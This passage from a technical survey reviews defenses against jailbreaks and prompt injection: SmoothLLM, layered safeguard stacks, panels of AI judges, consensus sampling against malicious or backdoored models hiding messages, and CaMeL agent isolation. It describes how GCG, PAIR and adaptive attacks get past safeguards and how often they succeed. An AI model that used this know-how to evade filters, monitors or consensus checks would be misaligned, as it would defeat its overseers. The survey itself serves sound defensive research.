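The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius, so an unfamiliar image can have a wrong label and a large certified radius. It also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples. An attacker who can't change the winning label may still bring the vote close to a tie, making the system abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a stricter certificate, requiring a clear lead throughout the radius, would address this.

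### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes characters in the prompt, since a prompt has no pixel values to which Gaussian noise could be added. It mainly defends against GCG, an attack that appends a string of odd-looking characters to a forbidden request. GCG finds this suffix using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and typically needs about 256,000 queries to the model.

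SmoothLLM makes up to about 20 copies of the whole prompt and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can replace characters scattered through the text, replace a consecutive run of them or insert new ones. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge marks each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose mark matches the majority.

The defense works because the search produces a suffix whose effect depends on its exact characters. Altering 10% of a suffix could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. The request itself remains readable after the same changes, so the model refuses it.

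Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Both are open models from 2023. Replacing scattered characters in each copy and voting over more than six copies brought both rates below 1%. Even two copies lowered the success rate to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes a fluent prompt and revises it after each failure. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

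The alterations also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, changing 5% of characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Fluent attacks and rewritten copies

A fluent attack might place a forbidden request inside a role-play scenario. Changing one letter in ten leaves the scenario readable, so the altered copies contain the same request and tend to get the same response.

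*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed rewriting the copies without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating them. Lin, Niu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). Their system, DR-Smoothing, alters characters or words at random and then rewrites the damaged text into normal language. The table shows their results on Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is another fluent attack. In the adaptive test, PAIR revised its prompts against the defended system.

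| Defense | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Adaptive PAIR succeeds | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Rewriting helped against fluent attacks and preserved much more of the model's usefulness. The figures for the two rewriting methods come from versions that learned, partly from jailbreak examples, which kind of rewriting to apply, so the methods may do worse against new kinds of attack.

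Most of the protection against GCG seems to come from altering the prompt rather than from voting. On Llama 2, DR-Smoothing held GCG's success rate to 0–0.8% with ten copies and 0.5–1.0% with two, depending on the type of alteration. An answer took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds without the defense.

A test on newer models was less encouraging. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tried 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources on six open models, without adapting the prompts to any defense. On average, 13.3% succeeded with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Four of the models refused every prompt when undefended, so a defense could lower the success rate only on the other two.

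Pratap and colleagues also conclude that SmoothLLM can make a model less safe, because the success rate of attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. That rise may be chance. When they tested a filter for improbable text, the success rate fell 13 points, to 11%, even though the filter flagged none of the prompts.

It is less clear why semantic smoothing did so much better in Lin and colleagues' tests. PAIR tunes its wording to a particular model, and rewriting may undo that tuning. Public jailbreaks may have spread because they work in many wordings and on many models. If so, rewriting would disrupt them less.

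### Guarantees for language models

Robey and colleagues also gave a formula for the chance that SmoothLLM blocks an attack. The formula assumes that the attack's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero.

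They therefore allow a small probability ε that an attack survives k or more changes. In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense alters 24 of the 240. They set k at 6 and ε at 5%. By their formula, about 98% of copies have at least six changes in the suffix, so each copy has at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. A vote of three copies would then block it 98.6% of the time. For a target of 95%, they suggest ten copies, more than the formula requires.

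However, the 5% is an average over many attack prompts, while the formula needs the probability for one particular prompt. If every attack works on 7% of its altered copies, a vote will block nearly all of them. If 7% of attacks work on every copy and the rest on none, the vote will block 93%, no matter how many copies it uses. The average is 7% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Similarly, MAKER's average error rate could be low even if there were a few moves that voting would not fix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

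Lin and colleagues avoid assumptions about characters and work directly with α, the probability that the model refuses one altered copy. They prove that a vote of N copies blocks the attack with probability of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

The bound requires α to be at least 89% for ten copies to have a 95% chance of blocking the attack. This is cautious, since an exact calculation gives about 70%. The bound guarantees protection only if α is high enough, and nobody knows α for an attack that hasn't happened yet. As with other majority votes, extra copies help the attacker if the model refuses fewer than half of them.

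Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried to provide a certificate closer to randomized smoothing's. Their system hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy, and they fine-tuned the model to judge requests from the remaining tokens. When each copy kept 70% of the tokens, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the time per answer rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds.

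They also report that this setting certifies safety against changes to 14.6 tokens on average, but their proof does not support that figure. A copy that keeps 70% of the tokens has a 70% chance of including any particular one, so changing a single token could change 70% of the votes in the worst case. The condition stated in their theorem is weaker than the one they derive in its proof. Under the proof's condition, the system could certify even one change only if each copy kept less than half the tokens. Keeping 10% could certify about six changes, but the model then scored only 34% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68% when copies kept 90%.

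The computation required is another obstacle. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples to calculate their certificates, far more than a system could run for each prompt. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to make certification more efficient by clustering and filtering the altered text, and calculates its radius on the filtered input.

Even a sound certificate of this type would offer little assurance against fluent attacks. It covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens, and someone who rewrites a request as a story can change every token.

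### Redundancy inside one network

A single network can also pool several views of an input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an image classifier that does this in two ways. First, it stacks four versions of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts in position and colour, and processes them together in one forward pass. The constant small movements of the human eye inspired this method.

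Second, it predicts from many of the network's layers instead of only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the predictions from most earlier layers were still "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers likewise had little effect on other layers, so the layers' votes seemed partly independent.

To combine the predictions, they designed a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, so that one very confident layer can't dominate. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score any layer gave that class, so that a class can't win because of one outlier. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each class and picks the class with the largest one.

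They tested the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. Their best version combined three such networks. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labeled correctly under attack, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, above the best published results of 74% and 43%. An ordinary average of ten separately trained networks had a robust accuracy of about 0% on CIFAR-10.

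In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the version of the defense with public code, without adversarial training, and designed attacks specifically for it.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, best version without adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Public version, no attack | 89% | 64% |
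| Public version, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Public version, attacks designed for it | 11% | 14% |

The layers had seemed to fail independently because each of the earlier attacks targeted only one of them. An attack on the whole ensemble could search for a change that made enough layers err at once, and it usually found one within the same limit on pixel changes.

### Apparent robustness from weak tests

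Most strong attacks on image classifiers use gradients to find small changes that make the right answer less likely, apply them and repeat. This works only if the gradients point towards a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong. A defense can make the gradients unhelpful without removing any of those images, which researchers call gradient masking. The search then gets stuck, and the tester counts the image as robust.

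Zhang and colleagues found that the defense's random noise made its output change erratically between nearly identical images, and that CrossMax also hid useful gradients. They then checked the original test by modifying the classifier so that every image was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the allowed limit. The original test's attack found one for only 60% of images, so it could easily have missed failures in the unmodified classifier too.

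Another reason Fort and Lakshminarayanan believed in their defense was that attacks on it often produced changes a person could interpret, such as dog-like features on a picture of a cat. Robust classifiers tend to have this property, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that a classifier can have it without being robust.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack mistakenly measured the change in each round from the previous round's image instead of the original. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the changes could reach 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the new version. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

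Fort also tested a stronger classifier with attacks that stayed within the limit, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than 14% but less than half the original claim. Some of the successful attacks may have changed the image enough to mislead people too. Fort showed a lecture audience two of the altered images with a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the classifier. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found other successful attacks in which the image did not visibly resemble the wrong class.

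An earlier paper, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), designed adaptive attacks against a similar defense, ensembles that classify several transformed versions of an image, and found the ensembles less robust than expected.

SmoothLLM is hard to test for a related reason. Its random character changes leave an attacker with no gradients to follow. Robey and colleagues optimized attacks against a simplified stand-in and found them no more effective than ordinary GCG attacks. The defense may be that robust against optimized suffixes, or the stand-in may have been a poor guide to the real system.

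Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty within its certified radius, because the proof covers every change within that radius, including those no one has thought to test. Computing Cohen and colleagues' certificate takes 100,000 forward passes, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier needs only one to give an answer.

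## Stacked safeguards and panels of judges under attack

Developers often protect a language model with layered safeguards, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this by measuring how often seven safeguards failed together.

### The gain from a second layer

Suppose two safeguards check the same prompt, and an attack succeeds only if it breaches both. The formula for how often two models are both wrong gives the attack's success rate, p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the safeguards' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard fails against 10% of attacks, both fail against 1% when their failures are independent and 6.4% when the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, the second safeguard still stops 36% of the attacks that breach the first,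 compared with 90% when failures are independent.

An attacker who adapts makes the correlation harder to define, because the prompt that defeats one safeguard may differ from the prompt that defeats another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ask three separate questions:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Do the safeguards fail on the same prompt? The formula applies to this case.
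- How many attacks get through when the attacker works against the whole stack at once?

A filter for strange text and a classifier that judges meaning might each let through some wording of the same request, even if no single wording gets past both.

### Attacks on each safeguard separately

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model comply with them. They ran a separate search against each safeguard, with three random seeds, and later repeated the tests with a second search method. An AI grader marked each answer as harmful or not.

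| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, first search | Attack success, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Improbable-text filter | Blocks prompts containing text the model finds very unlikely | 72% | 24% |
| Token check | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at an early layer | 75% | 21% |
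| Middle-layer probe | The same, at a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Safety instructions | Extra text in the prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | Votes over answers to four altered copies of the prompt, like SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Separate model that classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

Only the guard model and the perturbation vote measurably lowered the first search's success rate, and the vote lowered it only to 65%.

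Some correlation between safeguards would appear even if they did nothing, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three runs of the first search on the undefended model. The correlation in success between pairs of runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

The 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. None was distinguishable from the control, two runs with no safeguard, which had a correlation of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded the control, but by no more than 0.026, far less than the measurement uncertainty. Errors by the AI grader don't seem to explain this. When one of the researchers relabeled several hundred answers, most of them difficult cases, the control fell to 0.59 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

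The safeguards' failures overlapped heavily, but the overlap may come from the requests and the search rather than from a weakness that two particular safeguards share. After the researchers allowed for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard blocked so many attacks that few breaches were left to compare, so these correlations are weak evidence of diversity.

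### The same prompts against every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran 800 prompts from the searches through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, and the token check 7. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so the model answered as if they weren't there. These two safeguards therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally suggest an identical blind spot. The researchers recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison to reveal safeguards that do nothing.

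A high block rate can be misleading too. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed the outcome, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

Comparing results on identical prompts also gives a fairer measure of the perturbation vote. The vote reduced successful attacks from 76 to 54 on 100 prompts from the search against undefended Vicuna, and from 74 to 60 on 100 prompts from the search against the vote itself. On Llama 2, it did not reduce successful attacks in either test.

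### Attacks on the whole stack

Testing every combination of safeguards takes a lot of work, so an engineer might try to estimate a stack's strength from separate tests. The table's estimate is the share of requests that got past every safeguard in the stack when the first search was run against each one separately. The last column shows the result of running that search against the whole stack.

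| Stack | Strongest member alone | Estimate from separate tests | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter and token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety instructions | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token check and perturbation vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards without the guard model did better together than the strongest of them alone, but they still let through 57% of the requests. Based on their individual rates, only 14% would have gotten through if the six had failed independently.

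Testing the safeguards separately made the stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimates and the results to interactions between safeguards, but much of it could come from luck in the search. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both succeed on only about 67%. That is close to the estimates for the three pairs of safeguards that individually had no measurable effect. An estimate that requires several separate searches to succeed counts failures caused by bad luck as protection.

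### The cost in false refusals

Any safeguard in this stack could block a request, so each one could also add false refusals. The researchers tested for these with 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna failed to answer 8% of the harmless requests with no safeguard, 26% with the guard model and 39% with the safety instructions.

The safeguards tended to refuse the same requests. When they were tested separately, at least one safeguard refused 60% of the requests, compared with an expected 81% if their refusals had been independent. But the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. The safety instructions and the perturbation vote change how the model answers, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused alone. The full stack also answered only two of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a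 test of excessive refusal.

The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks and the full stack 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the other six safeguards therefore did not measurably improve protection against this search, while false refusals rose from 26% to 83%.

### Results that depend on the attack and the model

The guard model did much worse against the second search, which succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. The number of attempts can't explain the difference, because the second search tried a median of 24 prompts per request and the first tried 720. With no safeguard, the second search succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard seems to have added little protection against it. The safety instructions had made no difference against the first search but worked best against the second, which succeeded only 7% of the time. An engineer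 who tested with only one of these attacks could easily have kept the wrong safeguard for the other.

Both target models are small and date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The study deliberately used a weak main target, because researchers can measure whether safeguards fail together only if they sometimes fail. On Llama 2, the first search succeeded on about 15% of requests, and the control correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for a useful comparison. The method therefore works worst on strong defenses, which developers most need to understand. The study also tested only single user prompts, not longer conversations or prompt injection.

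Layered defenses look better in tests where the attacks aren't adapted to them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against 19 existing attacks with fixed limits on the number of queries. No single defense was always best, but well-chosen combinations blocked many attacks with little loss of usefulness.

Defenses have done much worse against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered pipeline that stopped an ordinary attack on every request in one test set. An attack designed for that pipeline succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

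### A layered system in production

False refusals don't have to accumulate as they did in the seven-safeguard stack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. Only the second stage can cause a refusal.

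In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. This figure isn't comparable with Alotaibi and Ahmed's 83%, because most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons, while their harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones. The design also matters, because each new layer can add false refusals in a stack where any layer can refuse, but this system's first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

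The arrangement gives up some redundancy, since an attack that the first stage classifies as harmless never reaches the second. A sensitive first stage reduces this risk. In an earlier version, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up different signals, so combining them could work better than using either alone.

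Merging two checks into one also improved the system. An older version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and it missed some attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Replacing the pair with a single classifier that read both together cut serious vulnerabilities from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The single classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair.

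### Panels of AI judges

Language models also act as judges that grade essays, code or other models' answers. Someone who submits a text can hide instructions in it to influence the grade. A panel of judges can resist this if the text fools only a minority of them.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested panels of three, five and seven models, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) analyses the results further. The panels used the majority verdict for comparisons and the median for numerical scores. An attack counted as successful if it reversed a comparison or moved a score by at least two points.

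Against panels of seven models with mixed architectures, the four attacks succeeded between 10% and 19% of the time. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies such panels as the strongest defense in the study. The table shows the results for the strongest attack.

| Judge or defense | Reported attack success |
|---|---|
| Most vulnerable single judge (Gemma-3-4B) | 73.8% |
| Least vulnerable single judge (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.9% |
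| Best single filter | 58.4% |
| Three filters combined | 42.1% |
| Panel of three | 39.4% |
| Panel of five | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 19.3% |

The larger panels clearly did better than any single judge. But the panel of three was not measurably better than Claude 3 Opus alone, and a panel of seven needs about seven times the computation of one judge.

The comparison with the filters is not entirely fair, because Maloyan and Namiot counted attacks that went undetected by the filters but attacks that changed the judgment for the panels. An undetected attack may still fail to fool the judge. Against the five individual judges, the strongest attack succeeded 59% of the time on average. If detection and success were unrelated, about 25% of attacks would both escape the combined filters and fool a judge, which is close to the result for the panel of five.

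Voting by itself doesn't explain why the panels did so well. If an attack fooled each of three judges independently 59% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong 63% of the time. Maloyan makes a similar point using the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes, and suggests that an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to the others. In tests with the strongest attack, prompts that fooled one judge worked on another 32% to 58% of the time, depending on the types of model. The larger panel also benefited from a rule requiring at least 60% agreement, which meant an attacker had to win five of seven votes instead of four.

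The panel results appear to come from attacks tuned to single judges. An attack tuned to the panel's combined verdict might do much better, as the attack on the layered pipeline did. The judges are also older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the percentages are a poor guide to current panels.

How a panel combines its scores can matter as much as its size. If six judges give an essay 3 out of 10 and hidden instructions make the seventh give it 10, the average rises to 4, but the median stays at 3. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, extended the median to judges that score several qualities at once. Their method finds the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. When they replaced some judges' scores with badly biased ones, this method was more accurate than averaging. Averaging is better when judges make only small, random errors.

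A median still depends on most judges being right. If four of the seven give the essay 10, the median is 10. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that even with no attacker, nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes.

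## Systems that abstain or isolate instead of voting

A majority vote returns an answer even when its members barely agree, and an attacker who can sway most of them controls the result. Two other designs avoid these problems but have drawbacks of their own. One returns an answer only if its models agree closely enough. The other fixes a plan of action before any model reads text that an attacker might have written.

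### Agreement as a condition for answering

The simplest system that abstains sends the same question to several models and returns an answer only if they all agree. The diverse ensembles tested on Humanity's Last Exam gave fewer wrong answers partly because they left more questions unanswered. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems, using four models from different families.

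| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Share answered if all four must agree | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

The perfect score on AIME comes from only ten problems. On two broader tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, because the models often made the same errors. Counting votes can't separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, since every count is the same. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a method for medical questions that therefore also uses the record of how the models reached their consensus.

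Requiring exact agreement works for short answers. But two models will almost never write the same essay or long program, so a system that requires a match on these tasks would almost always abstain.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces exact agreement with a comparison of probabilities. The goal is to protect against harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a vulnerability planted in a long program.

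A language model can score a text that another model wrote by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token, which gives its probability of producing the whole text. If a second model would have written the text with nearly the same probability as the first, releasing the text adds little risk, even if the first model is malicious.

The algorithm takes k models, the number s of models the operator assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It doesn't require knowing which models are safe.

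1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives this candidate.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Release the candidate with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the candidate is not released, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose three models can each output A, which is harmless, or B, which is harmful. Models 1 and 2 are safe, model 3 is malicious, and s is 2.

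| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 99% | 1% |
| Model 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all three | 66% | 34% |
| Average of the two lowest | 49.5% | 1% |
| Chance of release once drawn | 75% | 2.9% |

In a single round, the system releases A 49.5% of the time and B 1% of the time, and otherwise rejects the candidate. With up to four rounds, it releases A 92.1% of the time and B 1.9% of the time, and abstains the other 6%. Picking a model at random would produce B 34% of the time.

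A majority vote over one sample from each model would return B 2% of the time, so it does about as well here. Consensus sampling has an advantage when outputs are too long to match exactly, or when most of the models are malicious. For example, if model 2 also always produced B, the vote would return B every time. Consensus sampling with s set to 1 and four rounds would release B only 3.9% of the time, but it would abstain the rest of the time.

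### The guarantee and the limit on an attacker's influence

Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In the example with one malicious model, this limit is 4 × 1%, or 4%.

Each round draws a given output with probability equal to the average probability that the k models assign to it. Multiplying by the chance of release cancels that average and leaves the average of the output's s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average for any group of s models, including the safest group. Since there are at most R rounds, the system's total probability of releasing the output is at most R times the safest group's average.

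The guarantee holds for every definition of harm, so nobody has to define harm or build a detector for it. The guarantee is useful only if the safe models produce harmful outputs much less often than once in R attempts. Raising R reduces abstention but weakens the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk.

Kalai and colleagues also showed that the unsafe models have limited influence on a response. The algorithm gives the same results as a procedure in which only the safe models write the R candidates, and the unsafe models can affect only which candidate the system releases or whether it abstains. A choice among these R + 1 possibilities can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits per response with four rounds. Leaking a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits, would need at least 29 responses. Someone who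 can query the system repeatedly could still collect the number.

### Experiments and the need for overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious card number in its images. The altered images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never released an altered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

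With only 30 prompts, the true rate of altered images could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed on the probability of every image. The third source gave probability one to its own image and zero to everything else, which made its images easy to reject.

Safe models from different developers would agree much less. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It is 100% for identical models and zero for models that never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the probability that the system abstains after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 66% for four rounds and 12% for twenty.

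Small differences in style can almost eliminate the overlap between two models' outputs in a long text. Suppose a text requires repeated choices between two equally good wordings, and one safe model picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40%. Their overlap is 80% for one choice but about 4% for 100 choices. A malicious third model could then make the system reject about 98% of candidates in each round.

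Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke and to begin it with an unwanted prefix, which was different for each model. Consensus sampling, set to assume that only one model was safe, abstained on all 64 requests. Almost every complete answer contained a prefix that the other model would not have written.

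Narang and colleagues' alternative checks agreement at every token. In its simplest form, it gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to one. This kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and removed the prefixes from all of them. Faults shared by several models still reached the output. In a test with four models, they required three to support each token. When one, two or three of the models had been trained on bad advice, the system gave 1, 13 or 36 bad medical answers out of 80, respectively.

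Kalai and colleagues suggest using consensus sampling where safe models naturally agree, such as for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, several large models could give hints to a small trusted model that does the writing, so that the candidate outputs share a style.

They also expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, and the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak prompt often works on many models without any tampering. If it makes all of them produce harmful text, their outputs agree and the system releases the text.

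### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds, but if they all fail, it returns one of the rejected candidates. To choose it, the algorithm selects up to s candidates with the highest chances of release, adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave each one, and returns the candidate with the largest total.

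This adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here μ is the average risk of the safe models, Z is the chance that a round releases something, and ρ is the chance that the final selection returns something harmful. The proof treats the second term as negligible when R is large. However, (1 − Z)^R is the rate at which the original method would have abstained, and in the new method's tests that rate was about 72% or more.

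The final selection can also favour a malicious model. In the earlier example, the highest probability any model gives A is 99%, while the malicious model gives B 100%. If both outputs reach the final selection, the system returns B, which raises the overall chance of B from 1.9% to more than 5%.

The experiments used simulated unsafe models and counted a response as safe if a safe model had produced it. The table adds the share of requests answered by an unsafe model, which is the remainder after subtracting safe responses and abstentions.

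| Condition | Consensus sampling: safe | Abstained | Unsafe | Reliable version: safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The reliable version gave far more safe responses, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models. But it also gave more unsafe responses in every condition, about twice as many in two of them. It is better when leaving a request unanswered is a serious problem, but the original method is better when one harmful output could do serious damage.

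### Plans fixed before reading

Consensus sampling protects against untrustworthy models, but an agent built on a trustworthy model can still do harm if it reads a web page or email containing injected instructions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing such an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. CaMeL, a system published in 2025, implements this idea.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, illustrate the idea with a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

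1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software puts the summary into the message and sends it. The planning model never reads the notes or the summary.

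If the notes contain an instruction to forward them to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only write text, so the program still sends one message to one colleague. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that under a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

A wrong answer can still do damage if the program uses it as, say, a payment address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value and checks them against security policies before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document. Someone has to write these policies, and a mistake in one can let an unsafe call through.

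Isolating each agent may not protect a group of agents. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent included text from a database in an instruction to another agent. The second agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and planned an extra email, although both agents used CaMeL. On a larger set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL isolated each agent. None succeeded when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel. Task success fell modestly for the strongest models.

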